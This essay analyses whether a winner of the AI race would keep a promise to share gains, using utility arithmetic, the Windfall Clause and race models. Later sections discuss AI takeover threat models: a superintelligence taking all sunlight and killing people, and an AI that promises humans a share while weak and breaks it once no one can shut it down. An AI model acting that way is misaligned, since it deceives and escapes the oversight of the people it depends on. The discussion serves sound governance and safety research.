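# Would an AI winner keep a promise to share because sharing had become cheap?

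## The argument and the terms it depends on

According to the abundance argument, whoever wins the race to build advanced artificial intelligence would be so rich that keeping an earlier promise to share the gains would cost almost nothing, and the promise would therefore hold without anyone to enforce it. An "AI winner" is a company, founder, state or other group that ends the race with a lead nobody else can challenge. A "benefit-sharing pledge" is a promise, made before anyone knows who will win, to give others part of the gains.

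Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the argument its most concrete form in January 2026, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He was arguing against a fear, common among well-paid people in Silicon Valley, that the next few years are their last chance to get rich before AI makes human labour worthless and leaves them in a "permanent underclass". Alexander expects either annihilation or plenty for all, with only a "tiny shoreline" of possible futures in between where a few oligarchs capture everything. He told his readers they would be fine even in those futures, because Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so "your worst-case scenario is owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies."

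The line is half a joke, and Alexander later admitted that he had got the tone wrong. He gave the figures behind it in *Open Thread 415*. If AI multiplies the economy by 100, redistributing 1% of it would equal today's whole economy and keep people with no savings as well off as they are now. If the economy grows a millionfold, which is his figure for colonising the solar system, the necessary share falls to 0.0001%. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Many of the people getting rich from AI have expressed interest in giving, and he expects them to give the necessary share.

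A promise to share can be a proportional pledge or a fixed pledge. Amodei's pledge of a tenth of his wealth is proportional, so he would still owe a tenth if he owned galaxies. A promise of a moon for each person, or of today's standard of living for everyone, is fixed because it promises a set amount. Only a fixed pledge becomes a smaller share of the winner's wealth as the winner gets richer.

Taken apart, the argument has four premises:

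1. The AI winner will be immensely rich, by a factor that makes present fortunes look trivial.
2. What the winner promised to give is small beside that wealth.
3. A small cost needs only a small motive to outweigh it.
4. The winner has a motive of at least that size, such as a little kindness or a wish for thanks.

If all four are true, the winner keeps the promise and nobody has to make it do so.

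Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) had already stated the middle premises more carefully in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They imagine a state so rich that spending 0.1% of its GDP on foreign aid would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. For that state, the step from 0% to 0.1% may matter more than any later step to 1% or 10%. It hardly matters whether a poor state gives 0.1% or nothing, because 0.1% of its GDP would achieve little. Their other example is a social planner who cares mostly about consumers who want meat and only slightly about animals. She permits factory farming while her country has modest means, because it keeps meat cheap, but legislates against it once the country is rich enough. A planner who cared more about animals would legislate sooner, and one who did not care at all never would. They call this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity,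 after the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity.

The moon joke leaves out two parts of their treatment. First, they call epsilon-magnanimity desirable but do not predict it. Their advice for a world of plenty is to minimise the chance that the level of altruism ends up at exactly zero, which would be odd advice if premise 4 could be relied on. Second, they mention two ways of avoiding that outcome: many actors with different values each keep some influence over the future, or one extremely powerful actor happens to be magnanimous. Only the second is possible with a single AI winner.

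The other is a condition. Bostrom and colleagues apply the reasoning to aims that have a little support and "no direct opposition", and that lose out today only because resources are short. This condition matters because the winner might enjoy standing above everyone else, or fear that the recipients will use what they get against it. Either would give it a reason to refuse other than expense, and growing richer would not weaken that reason. Premise 3 assumes that the winner has no such reason.

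Different evidence bears on each premise. The first is a forecast, and the interesting question is what follows if it comes true. The second depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what the winner promised, since sharing money may come to require little sacrifice while sharing security and control still requires a lot. Surveys on relative standing and experiments that raise the sums at stake bear on the third. For the fourth, there is a historical record of what very rich people and states have given, how earlier technological leaders treated their promises, and what AI companies have done about theirs so far.

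### Promises that bind themselves

A promise is self-enforcing when the promiser prefers to keep it once the time comes, even though no court, rival or other outsider compels them to. Suppose that one winter Anna, who drives past Ben's door every morning, promises to take him to work. Stopping takes her a minute and she likes the company, so she wants to keep her promise each morning. In return, Ben promises to help her move house in June. In April he takes a job in another city. By June he has had all his lifts, and he still doesn't want to spend a Saturday carrying boxes. Making the promise got him to work, but he now gains nothing from the bargain by keeping it. Economists call this time inconsistency. Ben may still help because he is fond of Anna or would be ashamed not to, but those reasons come from outside the bargain.

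In the abundance argument, the AI winner is in Anna's position, but the way such pledges come about supports the suspicion that it would be in Ben's. Nobody yet knows who will build the decisive systems. Bostrom and colleagues point out that an insurance-like scheme suits most parties behind this veil of ignorance (the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing rules before knowing one's own place under them), because extra wealth matters less to people the more they already have. Each party promises a share of winnings it will probably never have, in return for a share if another party wins. Once the outcome is known, the winner has no further use for the insurance. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argued that everyone would favour sharing before the technology is complete, but that a party that gains an advantage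 is unlikely to share it, particularly with competitors or enemies.

### Who could hold a winner to its word

People keep ordinary promises despite time inconsistency because outsiders punish those who break them. Whether outsiders could punish an AI winner depends on the size of its lead. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could impose its will on all others, so by definition competitors could not hold it to a promise. Bostrom and colleagues think first-mover advantages might be strong enough to produce such a lead, in which case a single actor could determine the whole future.

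Courts are a less obvious case, since a pledge can be a valid contract, but a judgment binds only those whom somebody can force to obey it. *On owning galaxies*, a reply to Alexander and others, makes this point about property in general. Its example is a chief executive who has an AI loyal to him personally, and it asks whether he would step down because the board had the legal right to remove him. Cullen O'Keefe, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, was asked a similar question after a 2019 talk on the Windfall Clause, a contract under which AI firms would promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. He called it an outstanding problem for AI governance as a whole. He said the contract could at least be based in a country with the rule of law and enough police to enforce it, but he did not expect his project to settle the matter.

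Public opinion has influenced the powerful mostly because they need people to staff offices, buy products and serve as soldiers. Machines that can replace almost all human labour reduce that need. Bostrom and colleagues add that automated security and surveillance would make it easier for a regime to survive without support from the public or even wider elites, and so to keep a larger share of national output for its members.

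Alexander doubts that this would happen, at least for a company. In the comments under *on owning galaxies* he argues that AI systems will probably keep following their makers' written specifications, and that any change in the chief executive's favour would have to get past the alignment team, the shareholders and the government. An executive who tried it in secret would risk prison when he could have accepted a trillion dollars. Another commenter replied that it might be much easier for a company as a whole to turn its AI against the rest of the world.

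Alexander may well be right about the lone executive. If he is, the institutions that stop the coup will still be there to enforce the pledge, and nobody has to rely on sharing being cheap. The abundance argument matters most where those institutions have failed. Some of those cases also count against premise 4, because a founder who has just overridden his board, staff and government has given us reason to doubt that he honors obligations. That reason wouldn't apply to a state that reached the same position lawfully.

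### What there is to share

Nobody can judge premise 2 without knowing what the winner promised. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, sort the possibilities into three categories:

- **Financial proceeds**: a portion of AI companies' profits or of tax revenue, which could reach people as cash transfers, as equity in AI companies or through a global fund.
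- **Access to AI systems**: use of finished models through applications, programming interfaces or open-source releases, perhaps at lower prices in poorer countries.
- **Resources for developing AI**: computing power, data, technical talent, and information about how companies train their models.

Money, development resources and shared access serve different aims. Clare, Manning and Dennis, three of the report's contributors, note in a summary of the same title that money gives recipients the most freedom in how they use it but may do little for countries that want a say in the technology. Development resources would help such countries build their own systems, but they also spread technology with military uses, and diverting them could slow progress at the frontier. Shared access might be relatively practical to arrange, provided somebody guards against misuse.

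The distinction between benefit-sharing and power-sharing applies across the categories. Benefit-sharing provides money and services, which can make recipients much better off while leaving the balance of power roughly where it was. Power-sharing gives others capabilities or decision rights, such as the weights of a leading model (the trained numbers that make it work) or a veto over how the winner deploys its own models. The two overlap, because a large enough income that the winner cannot revoke will also buy capabilities. A fair rough test is whether the winner can take back what it shared. A company can cut off a customer's access overnight, but it cannot recall weights that somebody else has copied.

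Alexander's moon is a benefit by that test, because its inhabitant keeps it only as long as the owner of the galaxy allows. Alexander draws a similar line in *Open Thread 415*, where he calls coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny techno-oligarchy serious concerns, but more about democracy and freedom than about his readers ending up poor. So even if his version of the argument succeeds completely, it covers material comfort and leaves open who governs.

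### From a principle to a contract

The idea of promising in advance to share goes back at least to *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom proposed what he called the common good principle. According to *Superintelligence 28*, the principle is that nobody should build superintelligence except to benefit everyone and to serve ethical ideals that people widely share. Bostrom wanted people to adopt the principle early, while they still didn't know who would gain most from it. He also thought people might agree on a fair division more easily than one would expect, because they benefit less and less from additional resources, though he allowed that this effect might weaken in future if resources could buy things like extra time.

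The common good principle obliges nobody in particular. Bostrom also first proposed the idea that the Centre for the Governance of AI developed into the Windfall Clause, according to the EA Forum's *windfall clause* entry. O'Keefe presented the work as serving the principle, but stressed that he wanted more than an agreement in principle or a nice gesture. In theory, at least, the clause would legally bind the firms that signed it. He also said that the project dealt with the benefits of advanced AI and not with how to control it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the full proposal, in which firms promise to donate a share of very large profits, and the share rises as the profits do. It roughly defines a windfall as annual profits of 1% of the world's total economic output.

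The reasons given for a firm to sign all apply before the windfall. Signing could win goodwill among customers, help recruit researchers who care about such commitments, and make governments less inclined to tax the firm heavily or seize its assets. A company with a decisive advantage would need none of this. The expected cost also changes over time. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law permits directors to sign partly because the Clause costs little in expectation, since the large payments fall due only after a windfall, which is improbable. That reasoning is sound on the day of signing, but once the windfall arrives, the firm owes the full amount. For the winner to keep the promise without being forced to, that amount would have to look small to it even then.

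## Theory: what keeping the promise would cost

Whether a payment looks small depends on what the winner compares it with. Writers who think abundance makes sharing cheap usually assume logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of satisfaction. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 would then add as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Under this assumption, satisfaction equals the natural logarithm (ln) of wealth, so a doubling always adds ln 2, or about 0.69, and a tenfold increase adds about 2.30. These units are meaningful only for comparing gains and losses with one another.

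### A thousandfold expansion, seen from before it

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, argued in a 2018 talk that a huge increase in resources would make it foolish to fight over them. He developed the idea in an essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and a "Paretotopian" future is one that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. Drexler was writing about rivals deciding whether to cooperate, but the abundance argument depends on the same calculation by winners deciding whether to keep promises.

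He makes his point with diagrams, but it can also be shown with numbers. Two parties, A and B, each hold half of one unit of resources. Suppose first that the total grows by 50%. An even split takes each of them from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of ln 1.5 = 0.41. If A takes 90% instead, it ends up with 1.35 units and a gain of ln 2.7 = 0.99, while B drops from 0.5 to 0.15. The larger share more than doubles A's gain and gives B good reason to fight.

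Now suppose the total grows a thousandfold. An even split gives each party 500 units, a gain of ln 1000 = 6.91. If A takes 90%, it has 900 units and a gain of 7.50, while B still has 100 units, 200 times what it began with. Taking 90% instead of half adds ln 1.8 = 0.59 to A's gain of 6.91, an increase of less than a tenth, which hardly seems worth fighting over.

But taking 90% rather than half adds 0.59 to A's gain in both cases. Making the total a thousand times larger did not change A's reward for greed. The reward only looks small because the rest of A's gain is now so much larger.

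Drexler addresses this in a footnote. He imagines somebody living on $100,000 a year who faces one of two choices. The first is between staying at $100,000 and going up to $200,000, and the second is between going up to $100 million and going up to $200 million. Under logarithmic utility, the difference between the outcomes matters equally in both choices. Drexler thinks most people would care much more about doubling what they have now than about doubling an enormous windfall, and he is surely right. He concludes that an outcome's value depends on the position from which somebody views it. He says his argument requires decision-makers to face, in effect, a single decision about a large expansion rather than a series of smaller ones.

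This is a problem for a promise to share, because the winner has to keep it after the expansion. By then, someone who has $100 million and could have $200 million is choosing whether to double their current wealth, rather than choosing between two windfalls, and Drexler expects people to care about doubling their wealth. A person who has no galaxies may see little use for a second one, but may want it once they have the first. A founder might still compare his fortune with what he had before the expansion, but the abundance argument gives no reason to expect that he will.

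Drexler has another reason for expecting restraint, which is that a party trying to grab everything risks a conflict it could lose. This part of his case is much stronger. Suppose that a failed grab leaves A with only what it had at the start. With 50% growth, trying for 90% is still A's better bet unless the chance of failure is above 59%. With thousandfold growth, a chance of failure of just 8% is enough to make the even split better, because A now has so much to lose. While rivals can still resist, then, abundance really does favour sharing. A winner with a decisive advantage has no such rivals, and for it the extra 0.59 is simply a gain. (Drexler also replies briefly to worries about status and security, which are separate from the question of cost.)

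### The cost once the race is over

Suppose the winner holds W units when its promise falls due. Under logarithmic utility, giving away 10% lowers its satisfaction from ln W to ln 0.9W. The W cancels out, so the loss is 0.105 however much the winner owns. But the loss from giving away one unit shrinks as the winner's wealth grows, from 0.105 if it has 10 units to 0.0001 if it has 10,000.

The answer changes under other assumptions about the value of wealth. With linear utility (U = W), each additional unit is worth as much as the one before. With a utility such as U = −1/W, satisfaction soon levels off near a ceiling. Drexler notes that people can satisfy some desires completely, and a utility with a ceiling applies that idea to everything the winner wants.

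| How the winner values wealth | Giving 10%, out of 10 units | Giving 10%, out of 10,000 units | Giving 1 unit, out of 10 | Giving 1 unit, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (U = W) | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic (U = ln W) | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.0001 |
| With a ceiling (U = −1/W) | 0.011 | 0.000011 | 0.011 | 0.00000001 |

Each row has its own units of satisfaction, so the numbers can only be compared along a row and not down a column.

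Under logarithmic utility, a winner that gives away a fixed percentage of its wealth loses the same amount of satisfaction however rich it becomes. That loss shrinks with wealth (W) if the value of an extra unit falls faster than 1/W, and grows if it falls more slowly. For instance, under a square-root utility, which economists also use for people who dislike risk, a winner that becomes a thousand times richer loses about 32 times as much satisfaction as before by giving away 10%. If the pledge is a fixed amount, the loss of satisfaction shrinks as the winner gets richer under all of these assumptions except linear utility. A winner with linear utility gives up a shrinking fraction of its wealth but loses as much satisfaction as before.

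On the logarithmic assumption, keeping his pledge to give a tenth would therefore reduce Amodei's utility by as much if he owned a galaxy as it would today. This is somewhat reassuring, because someone willing to give 10% now would face no greater sacrifice later. But the reassurance depends on that willingness, since owning a galaxy would not make the sacrifice any smaller.

Which row best describes an actual winner depends on what the winner wants. The ceiling seems about right for a founder's private comforts, because one person can live in only so many houses. But a state that wants to spread its system of government, or a founder who wants to settle as many stars as possible, could find a use for every unit. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that the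 same can be true of people with impartial moral values, who may value resources more nearly in proportion to their amount. If each additional star could support as many happy lives as the last, a winner who cared about those lives would still place a high value on the final 10%. A high-minded winner might therefore find it harder than a selfish one to give resources to people who would use them for something else.

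### A guaranteed income in dollars

Suppose an AI winner has made a fixed pledge to give everyone alive $100,000 a year in today's money. For 8 billion people, that comes to $800 trillion a year. The April 2026 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026, at market exchange rates. The pledge would cost more than six times that, so nobody could keep it.

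If world output were a thousand times larger, the same promise would take 0.63% of it. If a winner received all of that output, paying would lower the logarithm of its income by about 0.006, which is less than a hundredth of what it would gain from a doubling. The abundance argument is strongest here, because enough growth makes a promise that is impossible today easily affordable.

The share of income needed to keep the promise depends on how much output grows and how much of it the winner receives. With Alexander's hundredfold growth, the promise would cost 6.3% of world output. It would cost the same 6.3% of the winner's income if output grew a thousandfold but the winner received only a tenth of it. The cost of a promise to everyone also rises with the population, so if the population grew as fast as output, the cost would never shrink as a share of output.

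The pledge becomes cheap because its recipients get an ever smaller share of the total. In the thousandfold economy, output per person would average almost $16 million a year. Somebody living on the guaranteed $100,000 would be several times better off than the average person is now, but would receive only 0.63% of the new average. Anyone who wanted to keep that share from shrinking would have to ask for a percentage of the total, which wouldn't become cheap in the same way.

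### What signing is worth and what breaking is worth

We can use an example from Forethought to quantify time inconsistency. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would fall to 1. Before they know who will win, they can agree to take 5,000 units each.

If the two sides race without an agreement, each has an even chance of getting 10,000 units, which gives a satisfaction of ln 10,000 = 9.21, or 1 unit, which gives ln 1 = 0. The average is 4.61, the same as the satisfaction of having 100 units for certain. The agreement guarantees each side 5,000 units, 50 times as much, so signing raises each side's expected satisfaction by ln 50 = 3.91, and both should be eager to sign.

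Then one side wins. The agreement leaves it with 5,000 of the 10,000 units, so breaking its word and keeping them all would double its resources, a gain of ln 2 = 0.69.

If the winner would control a million units instead of 10,000, the race is worth as much to each side as 1,000 units for certain, and an even split gives each side 500,000. The gain from signing therefore rises from 3.91 to ln 500 = 6.21. Breaking the agreement still doubles the winner's resources, so the gain from breaking it is still 0.69. Abundance thus gives both sides a stronger reason to make the promise but doesn't change the winner's reason to break it.

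However, an even split is a very generous promise. By Forethought's figures, the winner could promise the loser much less and both sides would still gain a lot by signing.

| Share promised to the loser | Loser ends up with | Gain to each side from signing | Gain to the winner from breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 units | 1.15 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 100 units | 2.30 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 1,000 units | 3.40 | 0.105 |
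| 50% | 5,000 units | 3.91 | 0.693 |

A promise of 1% gives the loser nearly three-fifths of the benefit of an even split, because the loser needs its first few units far more than its last few thousand. The winner would gain only about a seventieth as much by breaking this promise as by breaking a promise to split evenly. A promise of 0.1% would leave the loser with 10 units, exactly what it has today. These results support the intuition behind epsilon-magnanimity, the minimal generosity that Bostrom and colleagues described, and show that a proportional pledge can require little of the winner if the percentage is tiny. But a 0.1% promise would still leave the loser facing a rival with a thousand times its resources, and a calculation about wealth can't settle whether the loser could feel safe in that position.

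In this example, Forethought calculates that an even split suits both sides as long as each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. A leader that had already signed an even split would start to regret it when its chance passed 92.5%, which may be well before the race ends. If the sides haven't signed, one whose chance has reached 99% will not accept less than about 91% of the resources. By then, the surplus that the two sides can divide by agreeing has fallen to under 9% of all resources, from 98% at even odds.

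A larger prize helps, because the leader must be surer of winning before it regrets the promise. With a million units at stake, the regret begins when the leader's chance of winning reaches 95%, and with a trillion units, at 97.5%. No prize is large enough to remove the regret, because a leader that is certain of winning always prefers the whole prize to half of it.

Forethought reaches the same conclusion in words, arguing that a side confident of taking most of the resources by defecting has a strong self-interested reason to do so. Its essay therefore doesn't rely on sharing requiring little sacrifice. Instead, it considers ways to make defection fail, such as having the two powers grow in step so that each can always punish the other, building AI systems that enforce the terms even against the party that built them, or jointly creating an impartial force to police the agreement. Forethought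 is unsure whether any of these would work, though more hopeful than not, and if one did, the promise would not be self-enforcing.

### The Windfall Clause before and after a windfall

The Windfall Clause is a proportional pledge. In the illustrative schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, a firm gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of any profits beyond that. When they wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only firm that would have owed anything. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output.

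In their worked example, a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

Growth alone would not lighten this burden. O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately tie the payments to profits as a share of the world economy, not to their dollar value. If the firm and the world both became a thousand times richer, the firm would still owe a tenth of its profits. If its profits became a larger share of the world economy, it would owe more than a tenth. Under the same schedule, a firm whose profits equalled 10% of world output would give away 18% of them, and at half of world output it would give away 44%. In logarithmic terms, the cost rises from 0.10 when the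 firm owes a tenth to 0.57 when it owes 44%. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any firm passing the 10% mark, but an AI winner is the one kind of firm that might. A newer proposal, *The Intelligence Dividend*, sets the top rate at only 25% and starts collecting at 0.25% of world output, but its payments are also a percentage.

The legal case for signing also depends on cost. Directors of an American company must spend its money in the company's interest, and courts in Delaware, where many of the largest companies are incorporated, expect donations to be "reasonable". Those courts have used the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts as a guide, which was 10% of taxable income when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. The Clause could easily require more than that, so their argument relies on its low expected cost at signing.

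To show how low that could be, they imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year for ever, starting in 2060. Discounting those payments at 10% a year gives a present cost of $64.9 billion, and multiplying by the 1% chance gives $649 million. The Clause would be an expensive commitment but not an outlandish one, given that the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million.

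When the windfall arrives in 2060, the 1% chance has become a certainty and the 41-year wait is over. Discounted at the same 10%, the same payments are now worth about $4.9 trillion, roughly 7,500 times the figure that justified signing. The legal argument works because the firm will probably never be rich enough to owe much, but the abundance argument is about a firm that has become that rich.

O'Keefe and colleagues recognise much of this. They warn that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall would find the Clause more costly and be less likely to sign. They suggest that a firm's willingness to sign should count as evidence that it does not expect to win soon.

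"The Windfall Clause" defends judging the Clause by its expected cost by comparing it with stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He made more than $5.3 billion from them, before tax, in 2012 and 2013. Paying him that much in 2005 would have been absurd, but the grant was probably reasonable when Facebook made it. The comparison seems fair as a legal one. But a court could enforce Zuckerberg's contract, so it didn't matter whether Facebook still found the options cheap when he used them. If the courts couldn't reach an AI winner, it would matter a great deal whether the winner still found sharing cheap when the time came to pay.

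The payment schedule does make the change from cheap to costly more gradual. Payments start small, before profits reach windfall levels, so a firm might get used to paying. The total owed also rises smoothly, so evasion does not suddenly become attractive.

### Why a firm might stay in during the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives firms a reason to honour the Clause that doesn't depend on sharing being cheap: the Clause makes the race less dangerous. The paper extends an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which each firm decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest firm wins, and its level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the probability that the world avoids a disaster that would destroy the prize for everyone.

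In the model, how careful the leader is depends on how far ahead it is and how much it would hate to lose. The second factor, "enmity", runs from 0, when a rival's victory is as good as the leader's own, to 1, when it is as bad as the disaster. In equilibrium, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5 therefore chooses a safety of 0.5, which gives the world a 50% chance of survival. With the prize set at 1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.5.

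Suppose all the firms have signed a Clause under which the winner donates 62.5% of the prize, and each firm values a donated unit at 0.6 of a unit it keeps. The prize is now worth only 0.75 to the winner. Losing is also less bad, because a rival that won would have to give away most of the prize too, so effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The leader then chooses full safety, which makes it certain that there will be a prize, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

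Bova and colleagues find that this works over a wide range of conditions, and more often when the race is more dangerous. In their standard case with two firms, it is rational to pledge the entire prize as long as a donated unit is worth at least 0.6 of a kept one. Firms that learn who is ahead after signing rarely want to withdraw. The leader may wish the percentage were lower, but it usually prefers keeping the Clause to having none. They conclude that the Clause is "highly credible", since firms have no incentive to leave "in the middle of the competition".

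Bova and colleagues do not model whether the leader would still pay after it has won safely. It would have 0.75 if it paid and 1 if it refused. It stayed in the Clause to make the race safer, and that reason is gone once the race ends. The nearest case they cover is a leader so far ahead that it would be perfectly safe without any Clause, and they find that such a leader gains nothing from the Clause and ordinarily loses by it. They also acknowledge the worry that a firm with windfall profits might be able to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. They reply that firms have a powerful incentive to find credible ways of committing themselves beforehand, which is true, but firms would still have to find them.

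Abundance doesn't reduce the winner's proportional loss in this model, because paying takes a quarter of the prize's value however big the prize is. The winner would lose less if it had a better opinion of the recipients. If it valued a donated unit at 0.96 of a kept one, it would lose only 0.025 of the prize's value by paying. Letting the winner help choose where the money goes might improve its opinion that much, but would leave it with more of the influence that the donation was supposed to spread.

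A later race model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), finds a similar benefit. If the winner would take everything, fear of coming second pushes firms to deploy advanced AI too early. If rivals would share the prize equally, that pressure disappears, and each firm can wait until its own estimate of the risks favours deployment. The paper presents the Windfall Clause as a treaty that would guarantee the runner-up a payoff. The benefit depends on that guarantee, because a trailing firm that expects the winner to break its promise still faces a winner-take-all race and has no reason to slow down.

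## Theory: whether a low cost supplies a motive

A rich enough winner could keep a fixed pledge at almost no cost, but would still need a reason to pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that wealth does not supply that reason. He was answering people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and think superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources.

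Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with a shell of solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, or less than a billionth. Leaving a hole in the shell so that Earth still gets sunlight would therefore mean giving up that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault can easily afford to send you $77, but he won't. He would if he wanted to, but so would many people with far less money, so Yudkowsky concludes that giving depends heavily on whether someone wants to give and hardly at all on how rich they are.

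He makes the same point about energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, and Earth receives more sunlight than that. An AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive even in a small solar system, but one that didn't care would do slightly better by taking all the light. People also couldn't count on buying their sunlight back. You can sell Arnault a cookie for $77 only if he can't get one more cheaply elsewhere, and people would have little to sell if machines did their work better.

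### From indifferent machines to human winners

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* discusses minds with no interest in human welfare, and Yudkowsky says the comparison doesn't mean that Arnault has never done any good. Readers on the discussion forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, thought Arnault was an awkward example. He has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Most human winners would probably care a little too.

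But Arnault supports causes he chose, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and he hasn't chosen to support you. He also has a good reason to refuse strangers, even if each asks for little, because sending $77 to all 8 billion people would cost him $617 billion, more than three times his fortune. A benefit-sharing pledge avoids both problems because its recipients are already specified and its cost covers all of them.

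One commenter thought people would find it easier to ask for something they already had, such as Earth's sunlight, than for a gift. People who had lost their wages to AI could say something similar about their incomes, though the winner might not agree that it had taken anything from them.

### How much kindness is enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already answered this kind of argument in online exchanges with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so little that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would determine whether it did so. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that to treat fictional characters well. Christiano thinks minds with a jumble of preferences are quite likely to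 include a little kindness, and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agrees with him. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, but mainly for reasons other than indifference, such as fighting during the takeover.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong essay, argues that if we found a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, we probably wouldn't let it die out when saving it was safe and took a trivial share of our resources. The essay predicts that AIs will treat us similarly, leaving humanity comfortable but with only a sliver of the universe. It includes the caveat that this depends on the AIs having some minimal goodwill, which is much safer to assume of a human winner.

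The slight-kindness reply depends on which of two small numbers is larger. Let *c* be the satisfaction the winner loses by giving, *b* the satisfaction the recipients gain, and *w* the weight the winner puts on their satisfaction relative to its own. The weight *w* is 0 if the winner doesn't care about the recipients at all and 1 if it cares about them as much as about itself. The winner gives if *w* × *b* is greater than *c*.

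If one winner receives the whole output of an economy a thousand times larger than today's, paying everyone the guaranteed income of $100,000 a year lowers the winner's utility by 0.0064 on the logarithmic assumption. If people would otherwise live on $1,000 a year, the payment multiplies their income by about 100, which raises their utility by ln 100 = 4.6. A winner who treats humanity as one person will therefore pay if *w* is above 0.0064 ÷ 4.6 = 0.0014, or about one seven-hundredth. In an economy a million times larger than today's, *w* would only have to be above about one seven-hundred-thousandth.

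In the thousandfold economy, a winner who counted the gains of each of the 8 billion people separately would need to care about each person only about a six-trillionth as much as about itself. But few people's sympathy grows in proportion to the number of people in need, so one seven-hundredth seems the more cautious figure.

Yudkowsky is right that wealth can't raise *w* above zero. But if *w* is already slightly above zero, enough wealth can make it sufficient for the winner to keep a fixed pledge, such as the guaranteed income. Pledging a tenth of income lowers the winner's utility by 0.105 however rich the winner is. The winner would keep that pledge only if *w* were at least 1/70 in the thousandfold economy, or 1/135 in the millionfold one. Moving from the first economy to the second therefore roughly halves the *w* needed for the proportional pledge, but divides the *w* needed for the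 guaranteed income by a thousand. With linear utility, more wealth doesn't make even the fixed pledge easier to keep.

Soares also objected that kindness may aim at something other than what the recipients want. He guessed that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply grant its wishes. A founder with a mild wish to help might decide that people need his religion more than $100,000 a year. Converting them could cost him as little as paying them, and he would prefer it.

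### What the promise adds

So far, the winner's earlier promise has hardly come into it. A sufficiently kind winner would help people whether or not it had promised to, and could choose how. If the promise itself is to make a difference, the winner must also care about keeping its word, or about what others will think if it doesn't. That makes three possible motives for paying:

- **Kindness**: the winner wants other people to do well.
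- **Honour**: the winner wants to be someone who keeps promises.
- **Reputation**: the winner wants people to trust it later.

Kindness and honour can both survive a decisive advantage. Reputation mostly can't, because it matters only while the winner still needs somebody's trust.

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that doesn't care about people but is still weak enough for people to shut down. Humanity lets it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises to spend a good part of the universe's resources on a wonderful future for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break its promise, because it would have no sense of honour and nobody could punish it.

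Nobody could punish a human winner with a decisive advantage either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this position to the last round of a game, when the other player can no longer retaliate. They think European powers saw their treaties with Native Americans this way once the tribes could no longer resist. Those powers also had no spotless reputation to protect.

A human winner might still depend on somebody. A founder, for example, may need loyal colleagues, but they could be happy for him to break a promise to everyone else, especially if they got some of the money. A few commenters on LessWrong suggested that even a superintelligence might spare humanity in order to look trustworthy to any aliens it met later. That would be a real motive, but it is too uncertain to rely on.

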